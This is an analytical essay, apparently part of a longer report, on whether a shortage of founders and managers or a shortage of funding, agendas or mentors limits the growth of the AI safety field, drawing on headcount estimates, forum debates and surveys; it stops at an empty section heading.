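# Are Founders and Managers the Binding Constraint on AI Safety's Growth?

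## The field, its roles, and what a binding constraint is

AI safety is the field of research, policy work and advocacy that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. Technical researchers test models for dangerous abilities, try to understand how they work internally (interpretability), look for training methods that make models do what their developers intend (alignment), and find ways to get useful work from models that nobody fully trusts (AI control). Non-technical work covers regulation, standards, forecasting and public campaigning. The field's oldest organization dates from 2000, but most of its organizations are less than ten years old.

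Since about 2022, funders and heads of organizations have argued that a shortage of people who can start and run organizations, rather than a shortage of money, now limits the field's growth. Others in the field disagree. Some blame the concentration of philanthropic money in one funder and the small number of people who evaluate grants. Others think that too few lines of research are ready for a whole team to work on, or that newcomers cannot find experienced researchers to supervise them. A programme that trains founders is a poor use of money if they then find no funder or no organization worth founding.

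### Employers and headcounts

Five kinds of employer hire people to work on AI safety. AI companies such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have safety teams alongside the teams that build their models. Nonprofits include training programmes, campaign groups and research groups such as METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own, and Redwood Research, which works on AI control. Governments started late, with the UK's AI Security Institute dating from 2023 and the European AI Office from 2024. University groups usually consist of a professor, students and perhaps a few staff. Startups such as Goodfire, an interpretability company, raise money from investors and expect to sell products or services.

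The usual source for the size of the field is a pair of counts by Stephen McAleese. In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, McAleese (2022) used staff pages, LinkedIn and publication records to estimate the full-time equivalents (FTEs, so that two half-time people count as one) at each organization. The total was about 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs, with a range of 140 to 761 for the two together. A few months later, Hilton (2023), writing for the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, estimated 400 people in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, with a 90% interval of 200 to 1,000. Hilton's figure only partly corroborates McAleese's, because it averages three estimates, one of which was McAleese's list with small changes. The three estimates also varied widely, with averages for technical staff alone ranging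 from 196 to 580.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) repeated the exercise in September 2025 and found 604 technical FTEs at 67 active organizations, plus about 500 non-technical FTEs at 49 organizations. A rough sort of the technical list by employer, which is not in McAleese's analysis, gives about 250 people at nonprofits and independent groups, 135 in universities, 90 at four AI companies, 70 at startups and 50 in government. The technical organizations average nine FTEs each.

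On McAleese's figures, established organizations barely grew in total, and new ones supplied most of the increase. In 2022 McAleese named 21 technical groups individually, with 197 FTEs between them. The same groups have about 223 in the 2025 list. Anthropic and Apart Research grew a lot, several others shrank, and three closed. About 240 FTEs work at some thirty organizations that, by McAleese's dates, started in 2023 or later. The rest are at older groups that the 2022 count missed or lumped together as "other". This pattern is consistent with founders mattering a great deal, but also with existing organizations being unable to find managers, or with funders simply preferring to back new ventures.

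McAleese fitted exponential curves to the years from 2010 to 2025 and got growth of 24% a year for technical organizations and 21% for technical FTEs. But the 2025 model gives each organization its present headcount in every year since it began, so DeepMind's 30 safety staff already appear in 2010. This overstates past headcount and understates growth. Comparing the 2022 and 2025 counts gives about 26% a year for technical staff. For non-technical staff, McAleese reports roughly 30%, although a straight line, which has no constant percentage growth rate, fitted those data well. The two non-technical counts, 100 and 500, imply growth near 70% a year. Part of that increase comes from better searching. Twelve of the non-technical organizations in the 2025 table, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, existed by 2022 but are missing from the earlier table. They account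 for 123 of the 2025 table's 489 non-technical FTEs.

Readers of both counts found errors, which mostly suggest that the technical count is too low and the non-technical count too high. A reader at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley research group, commented on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that the true figure there was about 18, not McAleese's 10, that many Chinese groups were missing, and that the method measures people at AI safety organizations. It therefore misses academics who do the same work under another label. McAleese accepted the point, and had already suggested in the thread *what happened to the only 400 people work in ai safety* that academic work had probably grown faster than the new organizations. On the non-technical side, a staff member at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which has 25 FTEs in the table, thought perhaps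 a quarter of its work was relevant. A critic of the 2022 count made similar objections and thought 55 non-technical researchers was closer to the truth than the 93 listed.

Newer figures are even less precise. In May 2026, Marcus Abramovitch extrapolated McAleese's growth to about 1,400 FTEs in a comment on lukeprog (2026), *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. That post came from Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. A grantmaker there replied that 1,400 was probably too low, because McAleese had undercounted company staff and missed academics. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* gives the figure as "only a few thousand people", under a wider definition that includes everyone focused on the most important challenges from AI. Any total from 1,000 to 3,000 is plausible.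 For the question of what limits growth, this uncertainty matters less than the fact that none of these counts distinguishes leaders from the people they lead.

### Four jobs

In 2022, McAleese counted anyone working on AI safety as a "researcher", and the 2025 tables give one number per organization. Hilton estimated how many people work in supporting roles, with a mean of 770, but the 90% interval runs from 2 to 2,357, so the true number is essentially unknown.

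People in this debate use "founder", "leader" and "senior talent" almost interchangeably. This does little harm at a nonprofit with five staff, where one person may do everything, but the work involves four different jobs. Founding means starting an organization and being responsible for its direction, money and first hires. Managing people means directing other people's work, which includes agreeing on goals, noticing who is stuck, giving feedback, and deciding whom to hire and whom to let go. Leading research means choosing problems and a direction that turn out to be worth a team's time. Here, "research vision" means the ability to do this. Running operations means handling contracts, payroll, recruitment, finance and legal matters.

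These jobs are often split between different people or organisations. A professor leads research and supervises students while the university runs the payroll. A team lead at an AI company manages people without having to persuade donors. A manager at a training programme may look after researchers whose problems someone else chose. A founder also does not have to set the research direction. lukeprog describes grantmakers who find a gap in the field, outline a project to fill it, such as a public scorecard of AI companies, and then look for someone to run it. In this approach, called active grantmaking, the funder does part of the work people usually credit to the founder.

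It is important to distinguish these jobs because evidence about one is easily mistaken for evidence about another. If a nonprofit spends a year failing to hire a head of operations, that suggests a shortage in operations but is not evidence that the field lacks founders. The remedies also differ. An organization can often hire an accountant from outside the field within weeks, while research vision presumably takes years of doing research to develop, and it is unclear how far it can be taught.

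### What it means for a constraint to bind

A binding constraint is the input whose increase would raise the field's useful output most, while more of the other inputs would add little.

Suppose that donors' money covers 100 salaries. There are 12 leaders, whose own pay comes from elsewhere, and each can direct six people, which makes room for 72. The agendas available, meaning research programmes defined well enough for several people to work on them for a year or more, could occupy 90. Nobody can work without a salary, a leader and something to work on, so the number of people employed is the smallest of the three figures:

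staff = min(100, 6 × 12, 90) = 72

One more leader adds six jobs. More money adds none, because 28 salaries are already unused, and another agenda also adds none. Economists call the extra output from one more unit of a scarce input its shadow price. Here a leader's shadow price is six jobs and a salary's is zero. With three more leaders, employment reaches 90 and the agendas run out, so a sixteenth leader would add no jobs. If the original field had money for only 60 salaries, money would be the binding constraint. Each additional salary would then add a job, and another leader would add none, even though the number of leaders had not changed.

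The binding constraint therefore depends on the quantities at a particular time. Founders may have been the limit in 2022 but not now. The constraint may also differ between interpretability research and policy work at the same time.

The example assumes that no amount of one input can make up for a lack of another, but in practice some inputs can. Suppose the field spends 12 of its idle salaries on an assistant for each leader, and that with the paperwork gone each leader can direct seven people. The field then has 84 researchers and 12 assistants, which takes 96 salaries. Spending 24 more salaries therefore adds 12 researchers, even though leaders are scarce. Only four salaries remain, so a thirteenth leader could take on four people instead of six.

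The opposite of the strict minimum is a formula in which more of any input always helps a little. If output is proportional to the cube root of money × leaders × agendas, a field with 12 leaders and 100 salaries gains about 2.7% from one more leader and about 0.3% from one more salary. No input binds in the strict sense, but finding and developing another leader is the better buy as long as it costs less than about eight salaries. Much of the argument over founders is probably about this comparison of costs, although people phrase it in terms of the strict minimum.

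The inputs also produce one another. Leaders write agendas and bring in donors. If every new leader in the original example brings work for five more people and gifts that cover four more salaries, the shortage of leaders ends after fourteen additions instead of three. By then the field employs 156 people and money has become the limit. So if leaders do create agendas, someone who counts only today's agendas will underrate the value of a leader. Money can also produce leaders, because a year's salary may be what lets a researcher find out whether she can lead. lukeprog concedes that available founders are another bottleneck for new projects, but adds that grantmakers can produce more founders by spending more time looking for them. If this is right, the shortage of founders is partly a shortage of grantmakers.

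Money also varies by source and timing. lukeprog lists reasons why a good organization may have a funding gap that Coefficient Giving does not fill. The organization may, for instance, want to diversify its funders, and money from anyone else is scarcer, or it may be in a queue for a grantmaker's attention. In the example, the money for 100 salaries exists, but some of it comes with conditions and some comes late.

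Aaron Scher, commenting on the same post, asked for a production function to settle such matters. This would be a formula relating applicants, funding and grantmakers to impact. He distinguished cases by whether money and strong applicants were each plentiful, and judged that the field currently had much money and few strong applicants. He thought this was a reason to hire more grantmakers only if recruiting founders works, and he had seen no evidence that would justify confidence that it does. Without a production function, he thought, we should be sceptical of grantmakers who say they need more capacity, since nearly everyone thinks they do. The same goes for organization heads who say the field needs more people like them.

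The example is still simplified, because it counts jobs while the definition is about useful output. An argument by McAleese would connect the two. On the Alignment Forum, a website for technical AI safety research, the number of people who had published X posts over six months was roughly 80 divided by X to the power 2.3, which gives about 80 people with one post, 16 with two and six with three. If the 80 doubled, the total number of posts would double, so output would rise in step with headcount. But this holds only if the newcomers are as varied in ability as the people already there, and McAleese warned that more posts need not mean more progress. The argument also leaves out leadership. A badly led organization can employ thirty people for years and produce very little, yet look successful when measured by headcount.

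### Four signs of a binding constraint

We cannot observe the field's production function, so we have to infer it from indirect evidence. Development economists faced the same difficulty when they asked what held back poor countries. In 2005 Ricardo Hausmann, Dani Rodrik and Andrés Velasco proposed finding the one constraint whose removal would increase growth most and starting there, instead of working through a long list of desirable reforms. They called this method growth diagnostics. They contrasted Brazil, where interest rates were very high and businesses had more good projects than they could finance, with El Salvador, where credit was easy to get but investment stayed low because few projects were profitable. Cheaper loans would help Brazil but do little for El Salvador. AI safety resembles El Salvador in that its main funder cannot find enough to fund, but the comparison doesn't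 explain why good projects are missing.

Hausmann, Bailey Klinger and Rodrigo Wagner later turned the approach into a practical handbook with four signs to look for.

The first is a high shadow price. In an economy, market prices such as the interest rate for capital or the wage premium for schooling give a hint of it. Salaries in AI safety are a poor guide because nonprofits often set them by custom. Better hints are how long a post stays open, how often the preferred candidate declines, and how much money a funder would give up to get one more good founder.

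The second sign of a binding constraint is that output changes when the supply of that input changes. If money is the constraint, hiring should fall soon after a large donor withdraws and recover when another arrives. If leaders are the constraint, a change in funding should mostly affect organizations' bank balances.

Third, people work around a real shortage. For example, firms buy generators where the electricity supply fails. Active grantmaking looks like a similar workaround, since a funder with enough capable applicants would have little reason to recruit more. But a funder might also recruit because it has firm opinions about what the field should build, so active grantmaking alone does not prove a shortage.

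The last sign of a binding constraint is that those who need the scarce input least do best. Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner give the example of the Sahara, which has many camels and few hippopotamuses because water is scarce. This sign is the most useful of the four for telling the explanations apart, provided that we compare the right organizations. AI companies already have managers and don't depend on philanthropy, so their safety teams should thrive whether the field is short of managers or short of independent funders. Startups are more informative because they need founders as badly as nonprofits do but can raise money from investors. If startups flourish while nonprofits with equally able founders stall, that points to funding. If both are rare, and whatever gets founded grows quickly, that points to founders. University groups provide the opposite case, since they already have a professor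 in place and usually lack money for students and staff.

The table lists what each explanation predicts, and some predictions overlap. For instance, we should expect unspent money if there is a shortage of founders, a shortage of agendas, or a funder with too few people to read applications.

| Explanation | High shadow price | Output moves with the input | People work around the shortage | Who does best |
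|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders and managers | Funders hold money for which they would gladly find a credible founder; leadership posts stay open despite good pay | Hiring jumps when a capable leader arrives; new money mostly sits unspent | Funders design projects and recruit people to run them; researchers take on management out of duty | AI companies with managers already in place; solo researchers |
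| Concentrated funding | Competent teams shrink or close for want of money; a dollar from an independent funder is worth more to them than one from the main funder | Organizations start and hire soon after a new funder appears, with the same pool of leaders | Teams turn to investors, government contracts or small donors, or reshape their plans to suit the main funder | Startups, government institutes and company teams |
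| Agendas | Anyone with a well-defined programme gets money and staff quickly; able leaders ask what to work on | Several organizations hire at once after a new line of research opens | Teams replicate or extend other people's work; funders publish lists of problems | Work with ready-made problems, such as testing models |
| Mentorship | Places with a good supervisor draw far more able applicants than they can take, even where stipends are available | The number of newcomers who become useful follows the number of supervisors | Programmes rely on peer groups and part-time supervisors; employers hire only people who need no supervision | Employers that can recruit experienced researchers from other fields |

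## What funders and organization leaders have said

The claim that AI safety has more money than people able to use it began in effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and that supplied much of the field's early money and staff. Early versions of the claim also covered global health, pandemics and recruitment to the movement. Later versions cover only AI safety or part of it, and the people making the claim do not all name the same shortage.

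### Money ahead of people, 2021–22

In 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), the nonprofit's co-founder Benjamin Todd returned to an argument he first made in 2015, that donors' commitments to effective altruism were growing faster than the number of people who could put the money to use. He estimated the commitments at about $46 billion, nearly $40 billion of it from the foundation Good Ventures and the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and the movement's active members at about 7,400. He also estimated that the money had grown by 37% a year since 2015, while membership had recently grown by 10–20% a year. Todd warned that the figures were extremely rough and that he had mostly produced them off the top of his head.

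Todd called the surplus a "funding overhang" and illustrated it with round numbers that he described as semi-made-up. If donors have $50 billion and spend 2% of it a year, so that it lasts forever, they have $1 billion a year to spend. If the movement has 7,500 people, and 30% of them work on donors' money at $100,000 each, salaries come to $225 million and $775 million a year is left over. There would be a surplus whatever the percentage, because $1 billion would pay 10,000 people, more than the whole movement. But the surplus depends on the assumption that members' salaries are the only thing worth paying for. Todd accepted that donors could also pay academics and others outside the movement, but he thought they would then miss some especially good opportunities that need people who share its outlook.

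Todd concluded from this that three kinds of people were in short supply, and founders were only one of them. 80,000 Hours lists researchers who can think of ways to spend large sums, managers and research leads who can run the resulting projects, and grantmakers who can judge them. Todd would typically want a new donor to give over $3 million a year, and often over $10 million, to match the value of one more well-suited person in one of these roles. For supporting roles such as research assistants and operations staff, his range was $400,000 to $4 million. These figures are the closest anyone in this debate comes to stating a shadow price, but they reflect one adviser's preferences, not a trade that any funder made. He also estimated that about 1,000 early-career members were competing for perhaps 240 supporting jobs a year, and thought the number of leaders limited the number of such jobs.

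In a Twitter thread the same year, Todd (2021) named a shortage of leadership and of more and better ideas as the main bottleneck for projects that could spend $100 million a year well. He argued that three such projects would do more good than ten $10 million projects, even if each dollar achieved a third less. But people who can run a $100 million organization are much rarer than people who can start a group of five. Technical AI safety organizations averaged nine staff in 2025, so the thread is little evidence on whether the field lacks people who could start an organization of that size.

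Belief in the surplus peaked in May 2022, when William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, argued in *EA and the current funding situation* (MacAskill, 2022) that it would be very hard to effectively spend even the annual return on the movement's money, about $2 billion. He thought this would be hardest in areas such as AI risk, where few or no organizations could use such sums. He expected the work to take hundreds or thousands of people, and noted that "management and scaling organisations to large sizes are rarely people's favourite activities". He blamed incentives. Venture capitalists get people to take risks by making successful founders rich, which charities can't do. Critics also attack founders who make mistakes, but never people who fail to found an organization that should have existed.

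MacAskill's own figures show that a funder can have plenty of money and still reject most applications. FTX's charitable arm, the Future Fund, hoped to give away between $100 million and $1 billion that year, and it rejected more than 95% of the applications to its open call. The bar stayed high because the money always had other uses, such as cash transfers to poor people. MacAskill also pointed to the Gates Foundation, which gave away close to $6 billion a year, less than half of what its assets would earn at a 5% return. A gap between what very large donors own and what they spend therefore seems normal, and by itself is weak evidence that AI safety lacks founders.

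Two months later the surplus seemed to have gone. Todd (2022), in *Let's stop saying 'funding overhang'*, dropped the term he had helped to popularize and proposed talking instead about a funding bar, the standard a project must meet to get money. The bar rises when money is short and falls when it is plentiful. FTX went bankrupt that November, and a large part of the $46 billion turned out not to exist. The idea of a bar helps in interpreting later statements, because "we can't find enough good projects" always means too few projects meet some particular bar.

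### Applicants without places, 2023

In 2023, Marius Hobbhahn had just started Apollo Research, a London group that tests whether AI models deceive people, and was in the middle of its first hiring rounds. He argued that the field had 2 to 20 times as many suitable applicants as places. The lower figure counts people who could contribute within a month of starting, and the higher one counts people who could do so within six months with good supervision. He concluded that the field needed more organizations because existing ones were not growing fast enough to take these people in.

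Hobbhahn said he had no solid method for the range. He based it on the quality of Apollo's applicants, from whom he thought one could start a handful of new groups, and on seeing able people fail to get into training programmes or into Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and Redwood Research. The same person often applies to several of these places, so counting rejections overstates the number of people. He also drew on conversations with employers, who told him they turned good people away because they lacked money or staff to supervise them. Lack of money and lack of supervisors are rival explanations for the shortage, and a new organization would need both.

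His strongest argument was that little would be lost even if more than half of the new organizations failed, because most of their staff would otherwise have done no safety work and would come away with useful skills. He therefore wanted funders to offer a starter package, for example $100,000 to $300,000 a person for up to five people to try out a research direction for a year. The argument is convincing for junior staff but less so for founders and experienced researchers, who have usually left other work to take part. If the field lacks leaders, a failed organization has used up a year of a leader's time, and that loss is small only if the founder was not leading anyone before.

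Hobbhahn also estimated that a field of 100 to 500 people must grow roughly a thousandfold if making AI safe is about as hard as building the atomic bomb or landing on the Moon, projects that employed 130,000 and 400,000 people. He thought a handful of existing organizations could manage tenfold growth every four years or so, which is 78% a year, but that tenfold growth every two years would require new ones. Growth since then has been slower than either rate. McAleese's counts imply that technical staff grew 26% a year, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes ten years. Hobbhahn was right that the older organizations would not absorb the applicants, though the counts do not show why.

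Hobbhahn offered several reasons for the shortage of organizations without choosing between them. FTX's collapse had reduced the money available, earlier grants had made funders cautious, and people with both the technical judgement and the entrepreneurial skill might be rare. He also suspected that funders were waiting for good proposals while possible founders, seeing the funders hesitate, stayed where they were. Ajeya Cotra, who made technical grants at Open Philanthropy, answered that Open Philanthropy wanted to fund more projects but that a new founder would not necessarily find it easy to raise money there. Before starting Apollo, Hobbhahn had expected to struggle to find operations staff, but he found plenty.

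### Projects above the bar, 2024

Funders' statements are narrower than they sound when people repeat them. The clearest comes from Luke Muehlhauser, who posts as lukeprog and whose team at Open Philanthropy worked on AI governance and policy. In November 2024, he defended the organization against complaints about its funding choices in *lukeprog's Quick takes* (lukeprog, 2024). When a reader asked whether Good Ventures refused to fund right-of-center policy work, Muehlhauser confirmed that the foundation did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of it. He added that this should hardly affect anyone's plans, because the niche was short of good opportunities rather than money. He said other donors had millions of dollars available, perhaps tens of millions, and his team had found only a few projects above its bar "despite years of searching".

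The statement covers groups that work with conservative policymakers on catastrophic risks from AI, mainly in the United States. It does not cover interpretability, or even AI policy in general. lukeprog also said this niche in particular might be empty because most people who work on AI policy are left of center and know others who are too.

Oliver Habryka, who heads Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the same thread. He argued that Good Ventures supplied the great majority of the money that Open Philanthropy influenced, and that other donors rejected most of what Open Philanthropy sent them. Someone thinking of founding a conservative policy group would therefore reasonably expect trouble raising money and do something else. He also suspected that Muehlhauser had never met most of the people who could do the work well. On this account, the lack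 of funding causes the lack of founders, so a funder who sees no founders is wrong to conclude that founders are the constraint. Muehlhauser replied that his team had consistently found money for the opportunities it did come across. Neither man said how many groups had applied or why they were turned down, which one would need to know to settle the matter. Coefficient Giving, the name Open Philanthropy later took, has told other donors that some outstanding opportunities fall outside what Good Ventures will fund, and gave certain conservative groups working on AI policy as its example. That conflicts a little with Muehlhauser's claim.

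For technical research, people cite a remark by Peter Favaloro, who was then building a new team of technical grantmakers at Open Philanthropy. Favaloro wrote that when his colleagues tried to find out what they were missing, they were surprised at "how few excellent, shovel-ready" grants they found. He wrote this in brackets, in a sentence about how a shortage of grantmakers had held back technical grants for the past year or two, partly because Open Philanthropy had trouble hiring people with the technical knowledge. A small team that searches a field briefly will find mostly the projects that are already well known. "Shovel-ready" also excludes researchers who have a good idea but no organization, the group Hobbhahn was writing about.

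"Too few fundable projects" can describe quite different situations. Suppose twenty people apply to start organizations. Eight have a sound research plan but have never run anything, seven have run teams but have no clear plan, and five have both. A funder who insists on both backs five and reports a shortage. Teaching the first eight to manage would raise the number of fundable projects to thirteen, while giving the seven managers a clear plan would raise it to twelve. A funder willing to bet on anyone with either strength would back the same twenty applicants as they are. Favaloro and Muehlhauser reported the equivalent of the five but did not say what the others lacked.

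By the end of 2024, Todd was telling donors that there were funding gaps to fill. In *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now*, he estimated that organizations Good Ventures would not support had faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in a recent round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a smaller funder. Organizations that Good Ventures did support often got about 80% of their money from it, which he called an extreme degree of centralization. He also thought Open Philanthropy could easily miss new groups that needed less than $250,000. This is consistent with his 2021 view, because the amounts had changed and he was now writing about particular kinds of organization. But founders start small new groups, so on his later account money was tight for founders who were just starting out.

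### Kidd's case for founders, 2025

Ryan Kidd made the most direct claim for founders in *AI safety undervalues founders* (Kidd, November 2025), where he wrote that "training programs and founders are the primary constraints" on the field. He is co-executive director of MATS, a mentorship programme that trains and places AI safety researchers. He declared an obvious conflict of interest, described the post as a lot of hot takes with less support than he would like, and credited ChatGPT as co-author.

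The claim depends on the goal of making the field 10 to 100 times larger within eight years. Tenfold growth requires 33% a year, and hundredfold growth requires 78%. Kidd put the current growth in working researchers at 25% a year, which would make the field about six times larger in eight years. The bottom of his range is therefore not very far from the present path, and the case that only new founders and programmes can close the gap is much stronger near the top. Anyone who doubts that the field should be a hundred times larger has less reason to accept the claim.

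Most of the post explains why there are so few founders, and the main reason Kidd gives is status. Researchers get more respect than people who build organizations, and often better pay and easier access to shared offices and advisers. Nearly all the founders the field admires, such as Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research and Beth Barnes of METR, also do research. The 80,000 Hours podcast rarely interviews anyone who built a training programme. Founders have very high status in ordinary technology companies. Kidd also thinks that people worried about AI catastrophe tend to be cautious and theoretical, and so less likely to start things. Grantmakers then discouraged those who did by deliberately slowing the growth of young organizations, sometimes for fear of diluting the field's quality. Meanwhile, AI companies doubled or tripled in size every year.

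Kidd knows the field well, but his observations are thin evidence that status is a cause. Most admired founders are researchers, which fits his view that the field overlooks good organizers. But this would be equally true if research ability makes a safety organization good and these founders have earned their reputation. Pay is better evidence. If funders believed, as Todd did in 2021, that founders were worth millions of dollars a year, they would probably pay founders more than researchers. If Kidd is right that they don't, either they doubt the shortage or custom sets the salaries, as often happens in nonprofits.

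Most of Kidd's proposed remedies are cheap. He wants more interviews with founders, career guides that treat founding as a normal path, events and networks that introduce founders to funders, and calls for proposals that ask for new organizations and give examples. He answers the objection that great founders manage without help by noting that Y Combinator, the best-known startup incubator, has produced some great companies. He also says that without a workshop Lightcone Infrastructure ran in the winter of 2021–22, he would probably have found it hard to make the contacts that let MATS grow. One example can't show how many founders fail for lack of contacts, but a funder could test whether such contacts help by holding more workshops.

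### The reply to Kidd

Habryka most likely wrote the longest reply to Kidd. The writer refers to two essays he had published that week, and Kidd credits him with experience at the Long-Term Future Fund, where Habryka was a grantmaker. One of the reply's main arguments also appears in a comment under Habryka's name on MacAskill's 2022 post. That comment warned that visible money would fill the movement with people who had learned what funders like to hear, until nobody could tell them from the sincere ones. Economists call this a market for lemons, after used cars whose defects only the seller knows about.

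The reply supports founding more organizations but rejects Kidd's reasons. Its writer argues that growth does not depend on new founders. If the only aim is a larger field, he says, people should join Anthropic, DeepMind or FAR AI, a research nonprofit, which can absorb "tons of talent". He thinks the consequences would often be bad. McAleese's counts only partly support his argument, because Anthropic grew a lot while the established organizations as a whole barely grew. Even if McAleese undercounted company staff, it is hard to see that much capacity in his figures. Hobbhahn's rejected applicants had not found it two years earlier either.

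A stronger argument is that nothing corrects a bad founder. A nonprofit can survive without making anything useful because its donors don't use what it makes, whereas a company that sells something useless runs out of customers. MacAskill had also observed that bad nonprofits don't die, though he thought funders kept this in mind and often declined to renew first grants. The reply concludes that a founder in AI safety needs far better judgement about the problem than a startup founder needs about the market. Its writer expects that encouraging young people to found "AI safety" organizations will mostly produce firms that sell AI companies training environments, which are simulated tasks that models practise on. He guesses that such firms make matters worse. He wants founders who have their own strategic view, and who develop and prove it by publishing their thinking or by working for a long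 time under someone who has done so.

The critic also disputes that the field can grow first and filter later. Kidd had proposed handling weak newcomers with strict admissions and higher standards for grants. The critic answers that instead of leaving, people who feel excluded learn to imitate the signs of quality or press for lower standards, as he thinks has happened at elite universities. He says evaluators then learn less from each evaluation.

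Kidd replied that the typical founders in AI safety are those of Redwood, METR, Apollo, GovAI, MATS and a dozen or more similar groups, rather than those of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, the critic's central examples. He knew of about 150 organizations that promote AI safety and only two startups of the kind the critic feared. He agreed that founders should test their ideas thoroughly, but did not think they had to do so by writing on forums. He also reported little pressure from rejected applicants to lower standards, and said that MATS had raised its own with every round for four years.

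That last remark started the sharpest exchange. The critic found it obvious that the typical MATS participant had become worse over recent rounds, and claimed that half of them could not really explain why AI might threaten human existence. Kidd rejected this, citing rising scores for technical skill and an acceptance rate that had fallen from 33% in the summer of 2022 to 4.3% three years later. The critic replied that the acceptance rate would also fall if more people were learning to game the process, and Kidd agreed that the lower rate was not a rebuttal on its own. Kidd's scores track the ability to run experiments, while the critic cares about strategy. Kidd accepts that participants now spend more time on experiments and less on strategy, which he thinks is good.

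If the critic is right, an average new founder adds headcount but little useful output, and the scarce input is strategic judgement, which he has trouble recognizing in advance. According to the reply, the best founders also wrote a lot, but even this does not predict success very well, and its writer doesn't know what does. A funder can't act on a standard that nobody can apply in advance. The weakness of Kidd's programme is that it would produce many founders and leave later funders to find out which were good. The critic offered a bet on how well Goodfire, Transluce and several other organizations turn out, to be settled in five years by a small trusted panel. All of them had help from Halcyon Futures, an incubator that Kidd praised. The result would not show whether founders are the binding constraint, but it would give some evidence of how valuable an encouraged founder is.

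### What the speakers have at stake

Almost everyone cited in this section runs, funds or recruits for the thing they describe as scarce. The table gives each speaker's position and the scope of their claim.

| Date | Speaker | Position | What was short | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Todd (80,000 Hours) | Co-founder of a careers-advice nonprofit | People with ideas, managers and grantmakers | Effective altruism, mainly long-term causes and movement-building |
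| May 2022 | MacAskill | Philosopher, co-founder of effective altruism | Projects that can use large sums, and people willing to run them | All of effective altruism |
| 2023 | Hobbhahn | Head of a new research organization | Organizations with room to hire | AI safety, mainly technical |
| November 2024 | lukeprog | Grantmaker in AI policy | Projects above the bar | Right-of-center AI policy |
| Before Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for technical proposals | Favaloro | Grantmaker in technical research | Grantmakers, and excellent projects ready to start | Technical AI safety |
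| November 2025 | Kidd | Co-head of a training programme | Training programmes and founders | AI safety, if it is to grow 10 to 100 times in eight years |
| November 2025 | The reply to Kidd, probably Habryka | Head of the nonprofit that runs LessWrong | Founders with strategic judgement | AI safety |

The people making these claims have different interests at stake. Kidd's is the plainest, since his claim favours more money and respect for programmes like his own. He disclosed this interest at the top of his post, as Hobbhahn did in his. According to BlueDot Impact's *Why AI Safety Needs Founders*, a podcast interview with Kidd, MATS plans to grow tenfold again. Hobbhahn was asking for organizations that would compete with Apollo for grants and applicants, so his conclusion went partly against his interest. A funder that says money is not the problem is answering critics who want more of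 its money. Favaloro gave up that defence by admitting that his own team had been too small, though the admission also helped him recruit. Coefficient Giving's more recent appeals for grantmakers likewise both admit a shortage and help it recruit. Habryka runs a forum where people publish strategic writing, and the reply treats such writing as the best preparation for founding.

Speakers with a stake in the answer can still be right, and the people closest to a shortage are usually the first to notice it. But the speakers' agreement should count for less than their number suggests. Todd and MacAskill were looking at the same two fortunes. Most of the others work in organizations that share a few funders and offices, and they discuss these questions on the same two forums. The record includes very little from people who tried to start an organization and gave up, though they would know best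 whether they lacked money, an idea or a manager.

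## Surveys, interviews and job postings

Since 2023 several groups have asked employers and experts in AI safety what kinds of people they lack. These studies cover many more organizations than the essays and forum threads do, and most report a shortage of managers or senior people in general. They contain very little about founders, mainly because the researchers asked existing organizations whom they wanted to hire.

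### Two surveys of invited experts

The Meta Coordination Forum is a meeting for people who run effective altruism's community-building organizations. For the 2023 meeting, Justen, Base and Li, who worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), sent a survey to 54 AI safety experts at organizations such as OpenAI, DeepMind, Redwood Research and GovAI. Nineteen (35%) answered. Eight worked on governance, eight on technical research and three on both.

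Survey respondents said which groups the field should do more to reach, allowing for how hard each is to win over. They most wanted information security experts, followed by academics in machine learning or computer science and promising doctoral students in machine learning. These are professions and stages of study, so the ranking cannot show whether the field lacks managers, who could come from any of them. Respondents came closest to asking for leaders in the open answers, where they wanted senior researchers and "executors" in technical work. The open answers also listed "too much funding" among things going badly. Justen and colleagues compared these answers to a brainstorm, because nobody evaluated anyone else's suggestions. They advised readers to treat the whole survey as the opinion of experts whom experienced CEA staff know well.

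A year later Rethink Priorities, a research organization, worked with CEA and 80,000 Hours to survey 25 people who attended the 2024 forum. It also helped email a shorter version to about 100 other organizations, but only seven replied, and it suspected that many of the emails had landed in junk folders. Attendees rated skills from 1 to 7 by how valuable it would be to recruit for them across the effective altruism movement over the next five years. Leadership and strategy, which were a single item, averaged 6.8, while philosophical training averaged 3.0. Several kinds of management also scored well, and many technical skills scored lower. Respondents agreed closely about leadership, though they disagreed about most other skills.

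The 6.8 is weak evidence about AI safety specifically. The organizers had chosen whom to invite with decisions about branding and funding in mind, and the attendees rated the needs of the whole movement. On average, they wanted only 27% of its resources to go to AI. A rating also doesn't measure what someone would give up to get the skill, and someone who rates leadership 7 out of 7 can also be short of money. The attendees' organizations said they could use another $86 million over the following year, with a median of $5 million each, before extra spending became less than half as cost-effective as their existing work.

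Rethink Priorities asked for something close to a shadow price. Respondents imagined a typical hiring round and stated how much money would make up for leaving the post empty. The average was $1.45 million for a senior post and about $272,000 for a junior one. They also stated how much money would make up for hiring their second choice instead of their first, which averaged about $455,000 for senior posts. The second choice for a senior post was therefore still worth roughly $1 million, about two-thirds as much as the first. This suggests that employers can find more than one suitable leader, but the question also covered senior researchers and fundraisers, and the answers typically ranged over a factor of 100 to 1,000. Respondents had thirty minutes for the whole survey, and two of them wrote afterwards that they had felt rushed.

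One employer who cited the ranking of skills wrote that there were tens or hundreds of people they would be keen to hire as researchers, but that people who could develop a strategy for a particular research area and carry it out on their own were much harder to find. This sounds more like a shortage of research vision than of management.

### Why organizations near twenty staff lack managers

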